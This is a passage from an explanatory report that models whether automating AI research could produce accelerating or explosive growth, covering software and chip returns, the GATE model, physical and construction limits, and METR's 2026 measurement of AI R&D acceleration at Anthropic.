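In the fourth case, successive doublings take 4.5, 6.6, 9.6 and 14 months, and keep getting longer. Progress would accelerate with these values of λ and β only if labour had at least 72% of the weight (1.01/1.40). Giving labour a third of the weight in the first chip case raises the ratio to 0.92. Progress would still accelerate, but would take about four years to become ten times as fast.

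### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the values in the third case to estimate how long AI progress would take to become ten times as fast. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of efficiency makes growth 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast. A tenfold speed-up therefore takes

log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings

They round this up to nine and add up the lengths of the doublings:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

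At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The equation fits infinitely many doublings into 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or 19 months. Growth becomes ten times as fast when a tenth of that time, or 1.9 months, is left, which is 17.1 months after the start. A three-month training run that began then would still be going when the equation reached infinity, so the equation must stop being accurate at about the time of the tenfold speed-up, if not earlier.

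The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- AI systems can do every task in AI research.
- The effective number of researchers rises in proportion to software quality.
- Compute, data and the time needed for training do not hold the research back.
- λ and β stay the same while efficiency improves about 370-fold.
- The first doubling takes 4.5 months. This comes from an estimate of training efficiency, and the efficiency of running models may be improving faster.

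The result is sensitive to the exponents. With λ at 1.40, the speed-up takes 27 months instead of 17 if the return is 1.2, and 11 months if it is 1.9. If λ is 0.75 and the return stays at 1.39, the speed-up takes 30 months and, more importantly, requires efficiency to improve about 60,000-fold instead of 370-fold. Researchers may run out of possible improvements before then.

Chan and colleagues also caution that economists have tested this kind of model mainly on growth of a few per cent a year. Their calculation starts with efficiency growing more than sixfold a year.

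### The jump at the start

The 17-month calculation assumes that progress starts at today's pace. But full automation would make a leading company's research workforce perhaps 1,000 times as large, which should speed up progress immediately, before any feedback from better software.

Under the law of motion, this jump is a factor of 1,000^λ. If λ is 1.40, progress would immediately become about 16,000 times as fast, which is not believable. It would become 16 times as fast with a λ of 0.4, which is close to the estimate for Stockfish. A λ of 1.40 therefore poorly predicts the effect of a sudden expansion, which is a reason to doubt it in the rest of the forecast too.

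Forethought guesses, more modestly, that full automation would cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. In the slowing case, if the first doubling took one month, efficiency would still rise 32-fold in the first year, or about five doublings, compared with 2.6 a year at the current sixfold rate. The sixth doubling would take more than six months. Progress in the first year thus depends more on the size of the initial jump in speed than on whether the return exceeds 1, and progress that year could be faster than in any year so far, even while slowing.

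### Adding chips back in

All of these forecasts hold the stock of chips constant. In practice, companies would keep buying chips, and AI systems could help design and make better ones. The semiconductor return applies most directly to this work, because it is the kind of research that the historical figures measure.

To combine the two kinds of research, let S be the efficiency of AI software and H the performance of a chip. With a fixed number of chips, the amount of AI labour is S × H, and it grows at the rate g_S + g_H. Let f_S and f_H be the shares of software and hardware research tasks that AI does. If human labour is constant and the tasks keep fixed weights, 1% more AI labour adds f_S% to software research effort and f_H% to hardware research effort. Under steady growth, progress equals the return multiplied by the growth in effort:

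g_S = r_S f_S (g_S + g_H)

g_H = r_H f_H (g_S + g_H)

Adding the two lines and dividing by g_S + g_H gives

1 = r_S f_S + r_H f_H

Growth speeds up if the right-hand side is larger than 1. The two returns add together, each weighted by the share of that research AI does, so neither kind of research has to pass this threshold alone. If the return is 1 for software and 5 for hardware, automating half of software research and a tenth of hardware research just reaches the threshold.

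Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, add the rest of the economy. When AI helps to produce goods and services, the additional output pays for more chips, which supply more AI labour. AI can also speed up research in other industries, which raises output further. With their estimates, growth becomes explosive if

f_S + 5f_H + f_Y + 0.5f_A > 1

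f_Y is the share of tasks that AI does in producing goods and services, and f_A is its share in other research. The 5 is Bloom and colleagues' estimate of the return to research in semiconductors. The coefficient of 1 on software is a round number between the estimates of 0.83 for Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software.

By this condition, if AI did only hardware research, it would have to do 20% of it to set off an explosion. If it did only software research, it would have to do all of it just to reach the threshold. If it did neither, it would have to do about two thirds of the tasks in both production and other research.

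Tractors led to more food, which fed more people, who could build better tractors. Davidson and colleagues ask why this did not have the same effect. Part of their answer is that ideas become harder to find much more quickly in the rest of the economy than in computing.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, with all of software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors automated. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. Putting these shares into the earlier condition gives 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.03, or 1.33. Hardware research contributes 0.25 of the 0.33 above 1, although AI does only 5% of that research.

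The 2025 version assumes that one input can always replace another, so a shortage of compute or data never stops progress. It also leaves out the time needed to build factories and the extra cost of expanding quickly. The 2026 paper considers bottlenecks and finds they do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over more tasks quickly enough.

### What chips do to the slowing case

Better chips are especially useful if AI research needs a lot of compute for experiments, because they increase both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. In the fourth case, labour has a third of the weight and experimental compute has the other two thirds. If both improve, software effort grows at

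g_H + g_S/3

With a software return of 1.39, steady growth requires g_S = 1.39 × (g_H + g_S/3), so software improves about 2.6 times as fast as hardware. AI labour, S × H, then grows 3.6 times as fast as hardware. For hardware research to keep up,

4.8 × f_H × 3.6 = 1, and therefore f_H ≈ 6%

If AI did more than about 6% of chip research, the slowing case would become an accelerating one. The threshold rises to about 17% if labour's weight in chip research is also only a third. Either share is small compared with full automation, so a shortage of experimental compute is much stronger evidence against a software-only explosion than against one that includes chips. But this calculation assumes that better chips replace old ones immediately.

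### How *GATE* sets its parameters

Epoch AI's *GATE* also models software and hardware together, but research there depends on spending rather than on the number of AI researchers. In GATE, automation raises income, and part of the increase pays for research and chips.

For both kinds of research, the model starts from a λ of 0.4, based on Stockfish. Dividing this by the return gives β:

software: 0.4 / 1.25 = 0.32

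hardware: 0.4 / 5.2 = 0.077

Measuring research input by spending instead of labour then lowers λ to 0.14 for both, and lowers the software return to 0.44 per dollar. At that return, doubling the software research budget would eventually raise efficiency by only about 35%.

The last parameter is the constant θ, which Epoch AI chooses so that current spending produces current growth. For software, growth is 70% a year and spending is $5 billion, enough for 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. For hardware, growth is 27.5% and spending is $100 billion. The $100 billion is extrapolated from Intel's $17.5 billion by assuming that about 100 firms do such research and that the second-largest spends half as much as Intel, the third-largest a third, and so on.

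The software values again show that growth can accelerate slowly even when the return is above 1. If AI researchers replaced spending as the input, we would use a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32. Each doubling would then take 95% as long as the last, and growth would become ten times as fast only after 41 doublings, far more than the model allows.

### Physical limits

*GATE* assumes that software progress, like hardware progress, slows in proportion to the fall in the number of doublings left before a maximum. Epoch AI gives the default maximum as 10,000 times the 2025 level in one place and 100,000 times in another, with a range from 50 times to 100 million times.

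The arguments behind these figures are rough. One is an estimate that an image classifier could in principle reach its current accuracy with ten billion times less training compute. Another is a comparison with the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, a trillion times fewer than Davidson's median estimate for training human-level AI. The third is that algorithms have improved about 10,000-fold since 2014 and could do so again.

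Adding this slowdown to the equation behind the 17-month calculation gives

growth rate ∝ A^0.39 × (1 − ln A / ln A_max)

where A starts at 1 and A_max is the maximum. The first factor rises as software improves and the second falls, so growth reaches a peak and then declines.

| Maximum improvement after full automation | Doublings available | Fastest pace, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
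| 50-fold | 5.6 | 1.1 times |
| 10,000-fold | 13.3 | 3.7 times |
| 100,000-fold | 16.6 | 7.3 times |
| 100 million-fold | 26.6 | 68 times |

With a maximum of 10,000, progress peaks after about two years at 3.7 times the starting pace and never becomes ten times as fast. This maximum allows the 8.5 doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation, but the slowdown begins well before they are complete. If the limit instead had no effect until software was very close to it, the 17 months would barely change.

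Under *GATE*'s assumption, growth speeds up at the start only if λ − β exceeds 1/ln(A_max), which is 0.11 for a maximum of 10,000. Epoch AI's own software values put λ − β at 0.08, so progress would slow from the first day of full automation, even though the return to research is 1.25. Improvements made before full automation also count toward the maximum. Between the start of 2025 and the end of 2026, software improving sixfold a year would use up about five of the 13 doublings the maximum allows.

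In the model, hardware can add at most 17 more doublings. Epoch AI sets a separate limit on total computing of 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, which would keep the heat from computers within 1% of the Earth's energy budget. That is about 20 billion times the model's assumed compute for running AI at the start of 2025, so heat would not restrict the early part of an explosion.

### Construction times

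A new chip plant takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production, according to the data on 635 plants that *GATE* uses. Even if construction began on the day of full automation, the tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' calculation would happen before the plant produced its first chips, so such plants could not contribute to it. Improvements to chips from existing plants could arrive sooner.

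In the slowing case, the new plants would open as software progress was slowing. The first three doublings would take about 21 months, and the fourth would take another 14 without more chips. If the stock of chips doubled after the third, a company would have twice the AI researchers and twice the compute for experiments. Progress would be 2^1.40, or 2.6, times as fast, and the fourth doubling would take about five months.

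Better designs also take time to spread. *GATE* assumes that 30% of the computing stock wears out each year. If companies only replaced worn-out chips, a new design would make up half of the stock after 2.3 years. They could expand faster, but at a rapidly rising price. In the model, the cost of additional compute relative to its normal price is

((1 + 2i)⁴ − 1) / 8i

where i is the amount added per year as a fraction of the existing stock. Adding half the stock costs 3.75 times the normal price per unit. Adding the whole stock costs ten times the normal price, and adding three times the stock costs 100 times. Epoch AI chose the exponent of 4 by judgement, because chipmaking depends on specialised machines and materials that are hard to supply quickly.

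These costs and delays do not change the semiconductor return of about 5, but they postpone its effect. A forecast that leaves them out, such as the six-year simulation, is likely to be too fast unless AI also speeds up construction. Human crews built the plants in the data between 1990 and 2020. Robots might work faster, but many of them would have to be built before they could do so on a large scale.

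## Checking the forecast against the speed-up measured in AI companies

No company has fully automated its research, but by late 2026 AI systems were doing enough of it that parts of the forecast could be tested. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

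METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

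### A doubling on Anthropic's index

METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score using the same method as the *Rosetta Stone* paper. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the scores rise in a straight line.

Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The real uncertainty is larger. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

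When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The doubling also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included newer internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Part of the rise may be a one-time jump from Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong, refits the graph and finds that such a jump, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matches the data quite well.

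Most of the METR team settled on a twofold speed-up for well-specified tasks, but they would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Outsiders cannot check much of their reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### How much to credit to AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this judgement very uncertain. If the pace of progress had doubled, this would mean AI alone had made it about 1.8 times as fast.

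METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not explain why it lasted. But one employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and people supervised the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But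 six months of data are little help in predicting when AI will take over the last tasks, which have the largest effect on the speed of research.

The 80% figure may overstate AI's contribution for another reason. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experimental compute is a separate input. After accounting for growth in experimental compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

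He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is research labour and K is compute for research. If AI doubles L and the company also raises K to twice its earlier trend, progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain in logarithmic terms. Without the extra compute, labour would have to rise 3.5-fold to double progress.

A software-only forecast holds the stock of chips constant, so to test it we have to leave out the part of the gain that came from extra chips. We have to do this even if the company bought those chips only because AI made its researchers faster, which would be a reason to credit AI with the whole gain.

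### Cotra's estimate of the labour uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its unredacted version.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. If they used to account for two thirds of the growth in effective compute, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double that growth rate. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

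Labour is also only one input to better algorithms. If labour and experimental compute have equal weight, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a 2- to 3-fold speed-up needs 4- to 9-fold more labour. Faster progress then uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift needed today is about 10-fold. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day, which is worth more than hiring ten times as many people.

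Cotra concludes that Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

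### Checking the reported uplift

Cotra's figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought.

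People often misjudge how much AI helps them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) covers a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI while believing it made them faster. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The true gain could be much higher, because the follow-up missed many of the programmers and tasks that benefit most.

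A researcher can also become much more productive without adding much to the company's progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. AI now makes those experiments worth running, but they were probably the less promising ones.

Another indication is the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. The inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

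### Inferring a return

Suppose that labour rose 4- to 12-fold and overall progress doubled as a result. The elasticity of progress with respect to labour, the percentage by which progress speeds up when labour rises by 1%, is then between

ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5 and ln 2 / ln 12 ≈ 0.28

The survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April gave the lower uplift, 4-fold, and the October polls gave the higher one. Cotra's range of 4 to 9 is not evidence here, because she assumed an elasticity of 0.5 to derive it.

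The likely errors would bias the estimated elasticity in opposite directions. If extra experimental compute produced half of the acceleration, AI sped up progress only 1.5-fold, and a 12-fold uplift gives an elasticity of 0.16. If staff exaggerated the uplift and it was really 3-fold, a full doubling of the pace of progress gives 0.63.

In the law of motion, this elasticity is λ multiplied by labour's weight. To get the return to labour we also have to divide by β. A year of faster progress contains some information about β. Let p be the speed of algorithmic progress compared with the old trend, m the labour uplift at the end of the year, w labour's weight, and g the old growth rate of efficiency. If staff and compute keep growing at their old rates,

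m^(λw) = p × e^(β(p − 1)g)

The exponential term represents the added difficulty of being ahead of the old trend. The table shows the uplift that each set of exponents from the forecast would require, assuming efficiency previously grew threefold a year. If we again assume that algorithms supplied two thirds of past growth, p is 2.5 when overall progress is twice as fast and 1.6 when it is 1.4 times as fast.

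| Exponents | Labour's weight | Uplift needed if progress is 1.4 times as fast | Uplift needed if progress is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (λ 1.40, β 1.01) | One third | 11 | 250 |
| AI (λ 1.40, β 1.01) | One half | 5 | 40 |
| Chips (λ 1, β 0.21) | One third | 6 | 44 |
| Chips (λ 1, β 0.21) | One half | 3 | 12 |

In the first row, progress is forecast to slow down after full automation. In that case, doubling the pace of progress for a year would have required a 250-fold uplift, far more than even Anthropic's staff report. So if AI did double the pace for a year, this case is too pessimistic. But if the speed-up was only 1.4 times, the required uplift would be 11-fold, almost exactly what the staff report.

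We can also solve for β. With a 12-fold uplift and λw at 0.47, a twofold speed-up implies a β of 0.15 and a return to labour of 3.2, well above the threshold of 1. A 1.4-fold speed-up implies a β of 1.05 and a return of 0.45. Both speed-ups are among METR's estimates, so we cannot yet tell from the assessment whether the return in AI research is above or below the threshold.

### The threshold of 15% per point

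Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI has to add to research before progress can sustain its own acceleration. Their condition multiplies three factors, whose product is the strength of the feedback loop:

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1

This calculation assumes a return to research of 1. The last factor is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit rise in ln A, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the product of the factors to exceed 1, the middle factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

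A rough estimate of the actual speed-up is 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and the April survey found a 4-fold uplift. Assuming no speed-up in February 2025, that works out to 4^(1/16), or about 1.09 per point. At that rate, the loop would have 56% of the strength it needs.

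Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that staff overestimated the uplift, and note that labour is only one part of research. If labour has a third of the weight, a 4-fold uplift adds 2.9% to research effort per point, and the loop has about a fifth of the necessary strength.

They expect the figure to be rising because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite a test of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

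The October polls do not show such a rise. On METR's trend, Anthropic's scores grew by about 29 points in a year. Even if AI had given no uplift in October 2025, reaching 12-fold a year later would mean growth by a factor of 12^(1/29) per point, which is again 9%.

A strong loop may also be temporary, because AI is better at improving some parts of training than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that uses half of a chip's capacity. AI may speed up the program quickly, but can make it at most twice as fast.

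### Naam's case for a weaker loop

The writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain an acceleration. When labour has a third of the weight, the calibration gives nearly the same range, from about 5 times with a 4-fold uplift over 16 points to about 11 times with a 2-fold uplift.

METR's finding allows a test, because a loop that is too weak to sustain an acceleration still raises the pace of progress. Let q be the strength of the loop, the product of the three factors. An initial gain in capability leads to a further gain q times as large, which leads to another q² times as large, and so on. The gains add up to

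1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

If Naam is right, q is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would eventually make progress 11% to 25% faster. That is less than the 1.3 times at the low end of METR's range. A doubling in the speed of progress would put q at 0.5, so the loop would have to be only twice as strong for q to reach 1. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling, the loop would have to be 2.3 times as strong, and if it accounts for less than half, at least 3 times. At METR's all-developer estimate of 1.4 times, it would have to be 3.5 times as strong.

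METR's finding therefore counts against a gap of 5 to 10 times, but the test assumes that progress has settled at its new pace. If a company suddenly starts using far more AI assistants, it gets a one-time boost that would make the loop look stronger than it is. Others besides Naam had also expected a small effect. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

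In November, Naam questioned the benchmarks themselves in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Internal data from OpenAI and Google show that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. If the same is true at Anthropic, a doubling on its index could reflect a much smaller gain in the ability to do research.

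METR accepts that the index favours tasks with checkable answers and may overstate progress, but it also saw evidence that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Progress on checkable tasks might be enough to speed up work on algorithms, because much of that work is checkable. Naam's comparison cannot settle the question for Anthropic because the company has not released similar data.

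### Data that would narrow the range

The disagreement over whether progress became 1.4 or 2 times as fast would be easier to resolve if companies published the compute used to train their models since 2024, because outsiders could then estimate algorithmic progress directly. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for efficiency to be measured at several scales, to separate new ideas from the benefits of larger training runs.

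Quarterly figures for research staff and experimental compute would test Tadepalli's explanation. If experimental compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before, it could not have caused the acceleration.

Companies could also disclose what share of research spending goes on running AI for their own researchers, which none of them publishes. Cunningham and colleagues show that the rise in research effort per index point equals this share multiplied by γ, which measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies suggest a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. If AI use took 20% of research spending, each point would add 3% to 6% to research effort. To reach the 15% threshold, AI use would have to take at least half of research spending.

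Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring uplift directly, with a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to productivity. A company could give a new model to some research teams a month before the others and compare what the teams achieve, instead of asking them how much faster they think they work. Cunningham and colleagues also want to know what share of technical advances AI produces. Success rates on real research tasks, like those from OpenAI, would show whether index points still mean the same thing as models improve.

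Anthropic already has much of this information. It showed METR its records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He said the company would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress. These calculations mostly require growth rates and spending shares, which would reveal less than a description of the methods behind them.
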